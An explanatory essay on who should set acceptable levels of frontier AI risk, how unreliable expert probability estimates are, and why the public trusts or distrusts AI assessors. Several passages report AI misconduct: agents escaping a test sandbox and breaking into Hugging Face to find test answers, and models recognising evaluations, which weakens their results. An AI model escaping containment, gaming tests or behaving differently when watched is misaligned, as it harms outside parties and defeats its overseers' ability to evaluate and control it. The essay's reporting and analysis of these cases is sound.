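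In Britain, Parliament has the main say over industrial hazards. According to the *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, a guide from the chemical engineering profession, elected representatives define the public's attitude to these risks, with support from experts and consultation with those who may benefit or be harmed. HSE published its first account of tolerable nuclear risk after the head of a public inquiry recommended it. Some experts objected that the subject was too difficult for most people and that discussing it would only provoke opposition. HSE replied that many people were already worried and ought to have an accurate account. This precedent is encouraging for anyone who wants elected governments to decide, because ministers set a limit and the regulator explained it in public.

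Frontier AI has no comparable limit. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are easier to test than a probability of disaster. But Ziosi and colleagues explain that these thresholds mainly show whether harm is possible and often leave out outside conditions, such as who is trying to build a weapon. A company that requires certain safeguards at a given capability level has accepted the remaining risk, even if it has never stated how large that risk is. Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers state a limit on risk first and use it to help set their capability thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define such limits.

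The law does not yet settle how much risk is acceptable. The European Union's code of practice requires developers who sign it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria, but it lets them define the acceptable level of risk. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

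Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the developer consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators where it is available, when setting its risk tolerance. The table gives the overall score, the score for setting a risk tolerance, and the score on that single criterion:

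| Developer | Overall | Setting a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% |
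| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |

Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning high-quality research and information shared through industry forums, which falls well short of public consultation. No developer stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm but doesn't say what probability of it would be too high.

The scores cover only what the frameworks contain, so a company may have consulted people without recording it there. The criterion also combines the public with regulators, who had offered little guidance to follow. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that had been rated. Even with these caveats, the public is still unlikely to have had a substantial part in setting any developer's tolerance, since a company that had involved the public would have good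 reason to mention it.

The experts in the Delphi study rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most responsibility for dealing with those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The MIT researchers note that this division is normal in aviation and other safety-critical industries, where compulsory standards, enforcement, legal liability and a general expectation of very low risk protect the people exposed. They consider comparable protections for AI new or missing, which leaves exposed people with little recourse and developers under little pressure.

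Experts broadly agree that AI companies should not set thresholds alone. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to +2 (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds received the lowest average score, −1.43. The experts also leaned against governments setting them alone (−0.42) and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). One of the statements they agreed with most was that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54).

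The experts surveyed were less enthusiastic about input from the general public. They rated it 0.66 on average, the lowest of six groups, compared with 1.04 for affected people and 1.12 for AI companies. Some worried that members of the public know too little about the technology to contribute much. An open consultation that ran alongside the survey attracted only 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey, which suggests that an open invitation is not enough to reach ordinary citizens. Others have proposed a more organised way for citizens to set the risk tolerance.

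The survey is weak evidence against leaving the decision to elected governments. Experts rejected the statement that governments should act *alone*, whereas the British arrangement includes experts and consultation. The respondents came mainly from a network that advises governments on AI policy, and fewer than half of those invited took part. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that a model that exceeds a risk limit should automatically be barred from release. Their main reservation was that current methods of estimating the risk are too unreliable to support such a rule.

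## Uncertainty and disagreement among the experts

If estimates of AI risk are as unreliable as some of the surveyed experts feared, limits would be hard to set, and governments and companies would also be asking people to accept decisions based on numbers nobody can defend.

### Why the risk is hard to estimate

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. Theory can sometimes fill such a gap. Astronomers have never seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate how often it happens because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency depends on size. They can also calculate roughly how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

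Specialists have no agreed model of this kind for AI. The outcome depends on what future systems can do and on companies, governments and attackers, who react to one another. The systems also change quickly. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months, so no single system builds up the long safety record that reassures airline passengers.

### The argument from unreliable probabilities

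The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk, the chance that AI wipes out humanity or does comparably permanent damage. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
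2. A probability can justify a limit only if the forecaster can support it with past cases, a sound theory or a proven record of good judgement.
3. Forecasters of existential risk from AI have none of these.
4. Governments should therefore not restrict AI development on the strength of such probabilities.

The first step matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. If a government stopped developers from releasing models for anyone to download, it would have to explain to the people and companies that benefit from those models why they should give them up because of a speculative risk.

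Most of the essay defends the third step. Forecasters have looked for precedents in animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. None of these indicates whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some researchers have turned to theory, estimating how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and the brain comparison doesn't address loss of control.

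That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Few changed their minds. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
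| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record can't show whom to believe, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters who exaggerate rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only a fraction ε = 0.01 of questions. On those questions, the expected gap between their logarithmic scores, a standard measure of accuracy, is of order ε, so the average gap over all questions is of order ε². Chance makes an average over *N* questions vary by about √(0.1/*N*). This variation must be much smaller than ε² for the gap to be detectable, so *N* has to be of order 1/ε⁴, or 100 million questions.

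This overstates the difficulty, because it assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation gives about 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%. A determined institute could collect that many. But the questions would have to be about other rare events, such as bank failures, and someone who is good at forecasting those may not be good at forecasting human extinction.

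Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Forecasters also have a reason to err upwards, because logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that experts may have reasons to underestimate the risk too, but set these aside, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. They do not object to forecasting itself, and they favour policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible.

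### Deciding without a reliable number

The weakest part of the argument is what it allows governments to do in the meantime. If officials disregard every estimate, development continues and the public bears whatever risk there is. The principle about freedom protects developers from poorly justified restrictions but doesn't protect the people they expose to poorly understood dangers. One reader commented on the essay to ask whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk, which is a confident claim about a risk they think nobody can estimate. They left the argument for it to a later essay.

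A regulator who calls a risk "low" still has some range of probabilities in mind, and readers have to guess what it is. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that explicit probabilities at least let others track who tends to be right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people misread numbers too. They cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower.

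Often a government doesn't need a precise figure. Suppose a catastrophe would do damage *H*, and a policy that costs *C* would remove a share *r* of the chance that it happens. The policy is worth its cost if the probability *p* satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*)

In an example with invented numbers, *H* is $100 trillion. Compulsory outside testing costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.1%. A moratorium costs $1 trillion and removes half the risk, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 2%. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' median of 0.38% should favour the testing and oppose the moratorium, while someone who accepts the AI experts' 3% should favour both. The disagreement matters a great deal for the moratorium but hardly at all for the testing, although the superforecasters who gave almost zero would reject both.

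Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably accept some measures of the first kind, but their test is stricter because it requires a policy to help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who commented on uncertainty asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Much of the dispute is about which level of risk to assume by default, and forecasts cannot settle that.

The formula also needs the probability of catastrophe *without* the policy, but forecasters usually report a probability that includes whatever precautions they expect. Another reader of the essay pointed out that this problem is worse for AI than for climate change, where one can describe a world that makes no effort to cut emissions. AI companies make their models more controllable partly because customers want that, so it is hard to say what AI development without safety work would look like. The MIT Delphi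 study partly addressed this problem by asking for estimates with and without additional safeguards.

Governments can also justify a policy to the public without citing a probability. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They don't estimate the probability of harm, but voters can still examine each claim and reject any that seem wrong.

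The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. Readers can tell from this figure how worried Nanda is, but not why. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who gave no number and spoke only of a "meaningful risk" of losing control soon. A warning is no better justified without a number, so the public needs the experts' reasons in both cases.

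### What surveys of AI researchers measure

News reports often say that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. The figure comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kestin and Soares, who adapted the question for their Harvard audience, report that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

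Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. Wording had a far larger effect on forecast dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date moved by more than 69 years depending on whether the researchers considered machines that can do most human jobs or the full automation of labour. These events differ somewhat, but not obviously by enough to explain a gap of seven decades.

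Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist, and Dietterich thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. The question behind the famous 5% figure contains no such assumption, so this criticism applies less to it. But he also doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis, and that criticism does apply to the 5% figure. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern,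 and that at least one survey should measure this.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by researchers at University College London. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses from people working in 92 countries. The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

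The 3.4% slightly understates how many people had catastrophe in mind, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. All five categories together come to at most 12%, and some of those answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. Some people worried about malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered pandemics, but even on a generous count, existential risk is a minority concern.

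But the two results are compatible. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey estimated how likely an outcome was, while respondents to the London survey named what came to mind first. More than half of the AI Impacts respondents also thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Campaigners go too far when they cite the 5% as evidence that researchers are preoccupied with extinction, as do critics who cite the 3.4% as evidence that researchers dismiss it.

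In the London survey, 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Yet *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some opinions may have changed between the two surveys, but people can also think a technology is good on balance and want it to arrive more slowly.

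Both older surveys had low response rates, about 14% for AI Impacts and 7.6% for the London team, and those who replied may differ from those who didn't. The surveys also predate the models that many researchers now worry about.

Better surveys would not remove the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in the LEAP forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts resolved all their disagreements, the standard deviation would shrink by only about 30%.

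### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, but the dates for many forecasts about AI's abilities have now passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

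Todd includes his own errors. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI had reached 94% by September. In another AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

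Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%, although the same forecasters underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the predictions in AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016, to be about right overall. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The recent errors are mainly about what AI can do, and damage to society may lag behind ability, as economic effects have.

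Still, the record weakens one piece of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. They wrote that anyone who insists on using these probabilities should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because forecasting specialists have generally done better than subject specialists. But the superforecasters have recently done worse on AI progress. They expected the least from AI and also gave the lower estimates of extinction in 2022, and the two may be related.

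Underestimating progress can also lower estimates of catastrophe. The median LEAP expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. Someone who accepts both figures and considers rapid progress 30% likely should put the overall chance at 2.2% (0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1%). If recent events persuade them that rapid progress is 60% likely, the overall chance should rise to 3.4%, even if they have learned nothing new about whether people can control advanced AI. The 1% and 5% figures remain as hard to check as before.

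### When a model suspects a test

Direct tests let an evaluator observe a model instead of guessing about it, but they may not resolve these problems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a model it tested often considered that it might be under evaluation, and Anthropic had found something similar in its own audit of Mythos 5.2.

An invented example shows how much this can weaken a good result. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model passes only one time in ten, a pass reduces the 10% to about 1.1%, but if it recognises the test and passes nine times in ten, a pass reduces it only to about 9.1%. The published result would be the same in both cases, and evaluators don't know which calculation applies. A model can also suspect a test and behave exactly as it would anyway,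 so its suspicion is not evidence of bad aims.

Developers can also monitor models in ordinary use, often by having one AI system check the actions and written reasoning of another. The AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Evaluators may therefore become less certain about the models even as they run more tests.

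### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experiments on subjects other than AI suggest that experts can admit how little they know without losing much trust, although officials often fear that people will stop listening. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement that the true value might be different. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Giving a numerical range reduced it little or not at all.

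Overstating certainty can do more harm later than admitting uncertainty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed British adults a vaccine announcement that either sounded certain or acknowledged what scientists did not know, and then gave them information that conflicted with it. Those who had read the confident version reacted more negatively. The Cumbrian farmers had the same experience with the ministry's three-week ban.

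These findings favour publishing ranges and count somewhat against Anthropic's practice of rating misalignment risk in words alone. But an unemployment figure might be wrong by a fraction of a percentage point, while expert estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice's 2020 review of earlier experiments found that people generally take a margin of error well but often respond badly to news that experts disagree. AI experts disagree openly and often, so leaving the disagreement out of a report would not keep it from the public for long.

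## Trust in the people who do the assessing

A published range of estimates helps only readers who believe the assessors ran their tests properly and reported what they found. Hardly anyone can check this for a frontier model. Developers keep some of the evidence secret because it could help attackers or competitors, and specialists with access need weeks to work through it. Most people therefore judge the assessors instead, as patients do when they choose a surgeon but can't evaluate the surgery.

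In a 2000 study by the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich, 91 people rated 25 hazardous technologies and activities. When people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities in charge saw smaller risks and larger benefits. Trust had no significant connection with either judgement when people knew the hazard well. Regular users of AI know a good deal about its wrong answers, but almost none of them can tell from experience whether a model would sabotage safety research. Trust should therefore matter more for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones.

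### Easier to lose than to gain

Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that people lose trust faster than they gain it. He gave 103 university students 45 invented news items about a large nuclear power plant in their community. Some items reflected well on the managers, such as a year without reported safety problems, and others reflected badly on them, such as officials covering up a potential problem. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the management, and rated how strongly from 1 to 7.

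Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. The only good news that had a powerful effect on many students was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down, and a clean record had little effect by comparison.

This asymmetry can be rational. Suppose, with invented figures, that no serious failure comes to light in 99% of a careful operator's months and 90% of a careless operator's. A month in which a failure does come to light is ten times as likely under the careless operator (10% against 1%), so it should multiply the odds that the operator is careless by ten. A month without one should divide those odds by only 1.1 (99/90), so it would take about 24 such months to offset one bad month.

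Slovic also pointed out that journalists can report an accident or a lie because it is a definite event, while safe operation is hard to turn into news. People who distrust a company may avoid the contact with it that could change their minds.

In 2004, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon published a similar study of 396 people in Britain, on genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but part of the apparent asymmetry came from prior opinion, because people with firm views mostly interpreted events in line with those views and more Britons opposed modified food than supported it. Among people with intermediate views, bad news still had more effect. In 2005, Mathew White and Richard Eiser found that the asymmetry was weaker for general policies than for specific events, which suggests that Slovic's result was partly due to how concrete his bad news was.

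### Shared values and past performance

Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist distinguish two attitudes that people commonly call trust. They define confidence as an expectation, based on experience or evidence, that things will go as they have before. Trust, by their definition, is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to others because they seem to share one's values or intentions. An airline passenger can be confident in the airline's safety record without knowing or caring what its directors value.

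Confidence is hard to establish when the feared event is very rare. If the invented figures were instead a 1-in-1,000 monthly chance of catastrophe for a careless AI developer and a 1-in-10,000 chance for a careful one, a month without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely with either. It would take more than 200 years without one to shift the odds by a factor of ten towards the developer being careful. Smaller failures can provide more evidence, and developers can cite tests. But outsiders who cannot evaluate the tests have to rely on trust in the narrower sense and judge whether the developer shares their goals.

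Whether people think an assessor shares their values can also affect how they interpret the evidence. In experiments that Earle and Siegrist published in 2006, when an issue mattered to people morally, they tended to judge a manager's performance more favourably if the manager shared their values. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among those building it. Someone who agrees may see the company's higher misalignment rating as candour, while someone who thinks nobody should build such models may see it as an admission that the company is losing control. Another test result would probably not resolve their disagreement.

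### Does trust come first?

Advice to companies and regulators usually assumes that people accept a technology because they trust those who manage it. Poortinga and Pidgeon questioned this in 2005, using three sets of British survey data on genetically modified food. They compared two explanations. In the first, trust in regulators makes the risks seem smaller and the benefits larger to people, so they accept the food. In the second, people have a general view of the food, and their answers about trust, risk and benefit all reflect it. When they held acceptance constant, much of the connection between trust and perceived risk disappeared. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust was more a sign of acceptance than a cause of it.

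Surveys taken at one moment cannot show whether trust shaped people's opinion of a technology or the reverse, and many Britons had made up their minds about genetically modified food by the time they were surveyed. Opinion on AI may be less fixed, and it doesn't seem to follow from a single general feeling about the technology. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 57% of people who love AI and 62% of frequent users want more regulation of it. If liking AI made people trust its developers, these groups would probably be more content with the present rules, although a question about regulation measures trust only indirectly.

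If Poortinga and Pidgeon are right, a developer that hires more credible evaluators should not expect to win over people who oppose the technology. Hiring them is still worthwhile because they might find dangerous mistakes.

### Whom Americans trust with AI

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29% "not so much" and 45% "none at all"), while 24% had some (21%) or a lot (3%). The question did not specify what the leaders were to be trusted with, so some respondents may have been thinking of jobs or privacy. A person can also distrust a chief executive while believing the company's safety staff. Even so, such widespread distrust puts an AI company at a disadvantage when it publishes a reassuring assessment.

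Americans have doubts about the government too. In Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys, 62% of the public and 53% of the AI experts had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively. Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with the Democrats, asked people in October 2026 to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Body | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
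| A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Because respondents could pick only three options, the figures rank the options but do not measure how many people trust each one. The wording also favored the experts, since few people object to independence in the abstract. Navigator did not name an actual evaluator, so some respondents may have imagined a university professor. Many real evaluators come from the same small field as the developers, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI.

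Low trust in assessors can be justified. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that people should place trust well, which means withholding it from those who don't deserve it. This supports part of the case for leaving decisions to competent experts, because assessors should try to be reliable before they try to be liked. But it also means experts have to give outsiders a way to tell whether they are reliable.

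### When the developer assesses itself

A developer usually defines the capability threshold, tests the model against it, decides what the result means, and earns money if the model goes on sale. A small preference for good news in each borderline decision can add up and affect the outcome, even if nobody lies. Anthropic, for example, has a commercial interest in how it judges whether its threshold for automated research has been crossed.

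Developers have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but their finances reflect only part of the harm. Suppose a release would earn a $1 trillion company $10 billion in profit, while a catastrophe would destroy the company and cause $100 trillion in total damage. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, the company's expected loss is $5 billion, so the release looks profitable, but the expected loss to everyone combined is $500 billion. Other benefits might justify the release, but the company's accounts would not show whether they did. The company's managers also have personal reasons for caution, because they and their families would be among the victims.

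Readers can reasonably discount a reassuring report from a company with this conflict of interest, because the company might well have reached the same conclusion about a somewhat more dangerous model. A report that goes against the company's interest usually deserves more weight. Anthropic gains credibility when it raises a risk rating or withholds a model, at least among people who don't regard warnings about powerful AI as advertising for it.

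### From a failed test to a lawsuit

Conflicts of interest are a standing reason for doubt, but people often form a view of a company after one striking event. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause large public reactions. In its model, information about an event passes through "stations", which include scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station selects part of the information, interprets it and attaches values to it before passing it on. People then act on what they have heard, with effects such as lost sales, new rules and lawsuits, which may in turn affect other companies and technologies.

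Stations can also weaken a signal. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of indoor radon and driving without seat belts, well-documented dangers that drew little public interest. Assessors are stations too. In 1984, amid public alarm about contaminated food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency focused its assessment of the pesticide ethylene dibromide on those two routes. It knew that leaded petrol was another significant source, but the public heard about cancer risks from food and water and not from the air.

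One weakness of the amplification metaphor is that it suggests an original signal of the correct strength, whereas Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk to compare the public's view against. They offered the model as a framework for research and did not claim that it could predict which events would cause an outcry. The model is still useful for tracing what happened after a failed AI test in July 2026.

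OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents were involved and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

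This event did little direct damage. It was serious mainly because it suggested that a leading developer could not contain its own models during a safety evaluation. OpenAI and METR each published reports on it in August, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, asking for court orders and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

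California's lawsuit against OpenAI bears directly on whether people can rely on a company's account of its own risks. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

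These are allegations, and the gap between 80 and 27 would mean less if most of the undisclosed incidents were trivial. But if the state is right, the case resembles the cover-up in Slovic's study more than an accident. Suing companies over failures they report may also make them look less hard for the next one. Bonta's complaint partly avoids this problem by also targeting the alleged concealment.

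The break-in and the warnings that followed seem to have drawn attention to AI more than they changed opinions about it. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September, but Navigator Research found that the share who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 11% in August to 16% in September and 21% in October. Support for more regulation was 66%, up six points since December 2025. An election campaign was also under way, so nobody can attribute these changes to the break-in alone.

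### Three dismissals, two accounts

By the start of October, the dispute involved the people who assess the risks. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, and that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, worked on safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides.

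OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals on 9 October. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the way OpenAI had communicated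 about the dismissals discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and enforce it in a way that frightens its safety staff. Outsiders cannot see the messages, so Earle and Siegrist would expect them to side with whichever party seems to share their values. Outside evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where the problems are. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs after talking to an evaluator may say less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

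### Evaluators inside the companies

The main remedy proposed is to let outsiders see what employees see. Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised evaluators lasting access to the company's safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for such arrangements.

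Evaluators had long tested finished models shortly before release. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026) summarises interviews in which evaluators explained what deeper access would add. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI wanted to compare versions of a model saved at different points in training, which could show when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave the example of checking whether a model ever tried to undermine its own safety training. At present, outsiders have to rely on the company to look for this and report it honestly. Deeper access could also help when models recognise that they are being tested, because evaluators would no longer depend only on the finished model's behaviour.

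In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The arrangements are narrower than the word "employee-like" suggests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it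 won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. He also quoted the terms on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

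These terms improve on a report that only the company has checked. Readers can learn what the evaluators could not see, and a company that removes too much will look bad. But the rule about conversations gives OpenAI considerable control over what employees can reveal through an evaluator, which matters more after the October dismissals. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is normal practice for security flaws, which attackers could exploit, but it means the public learns later about a model that may already be in use inside the company.

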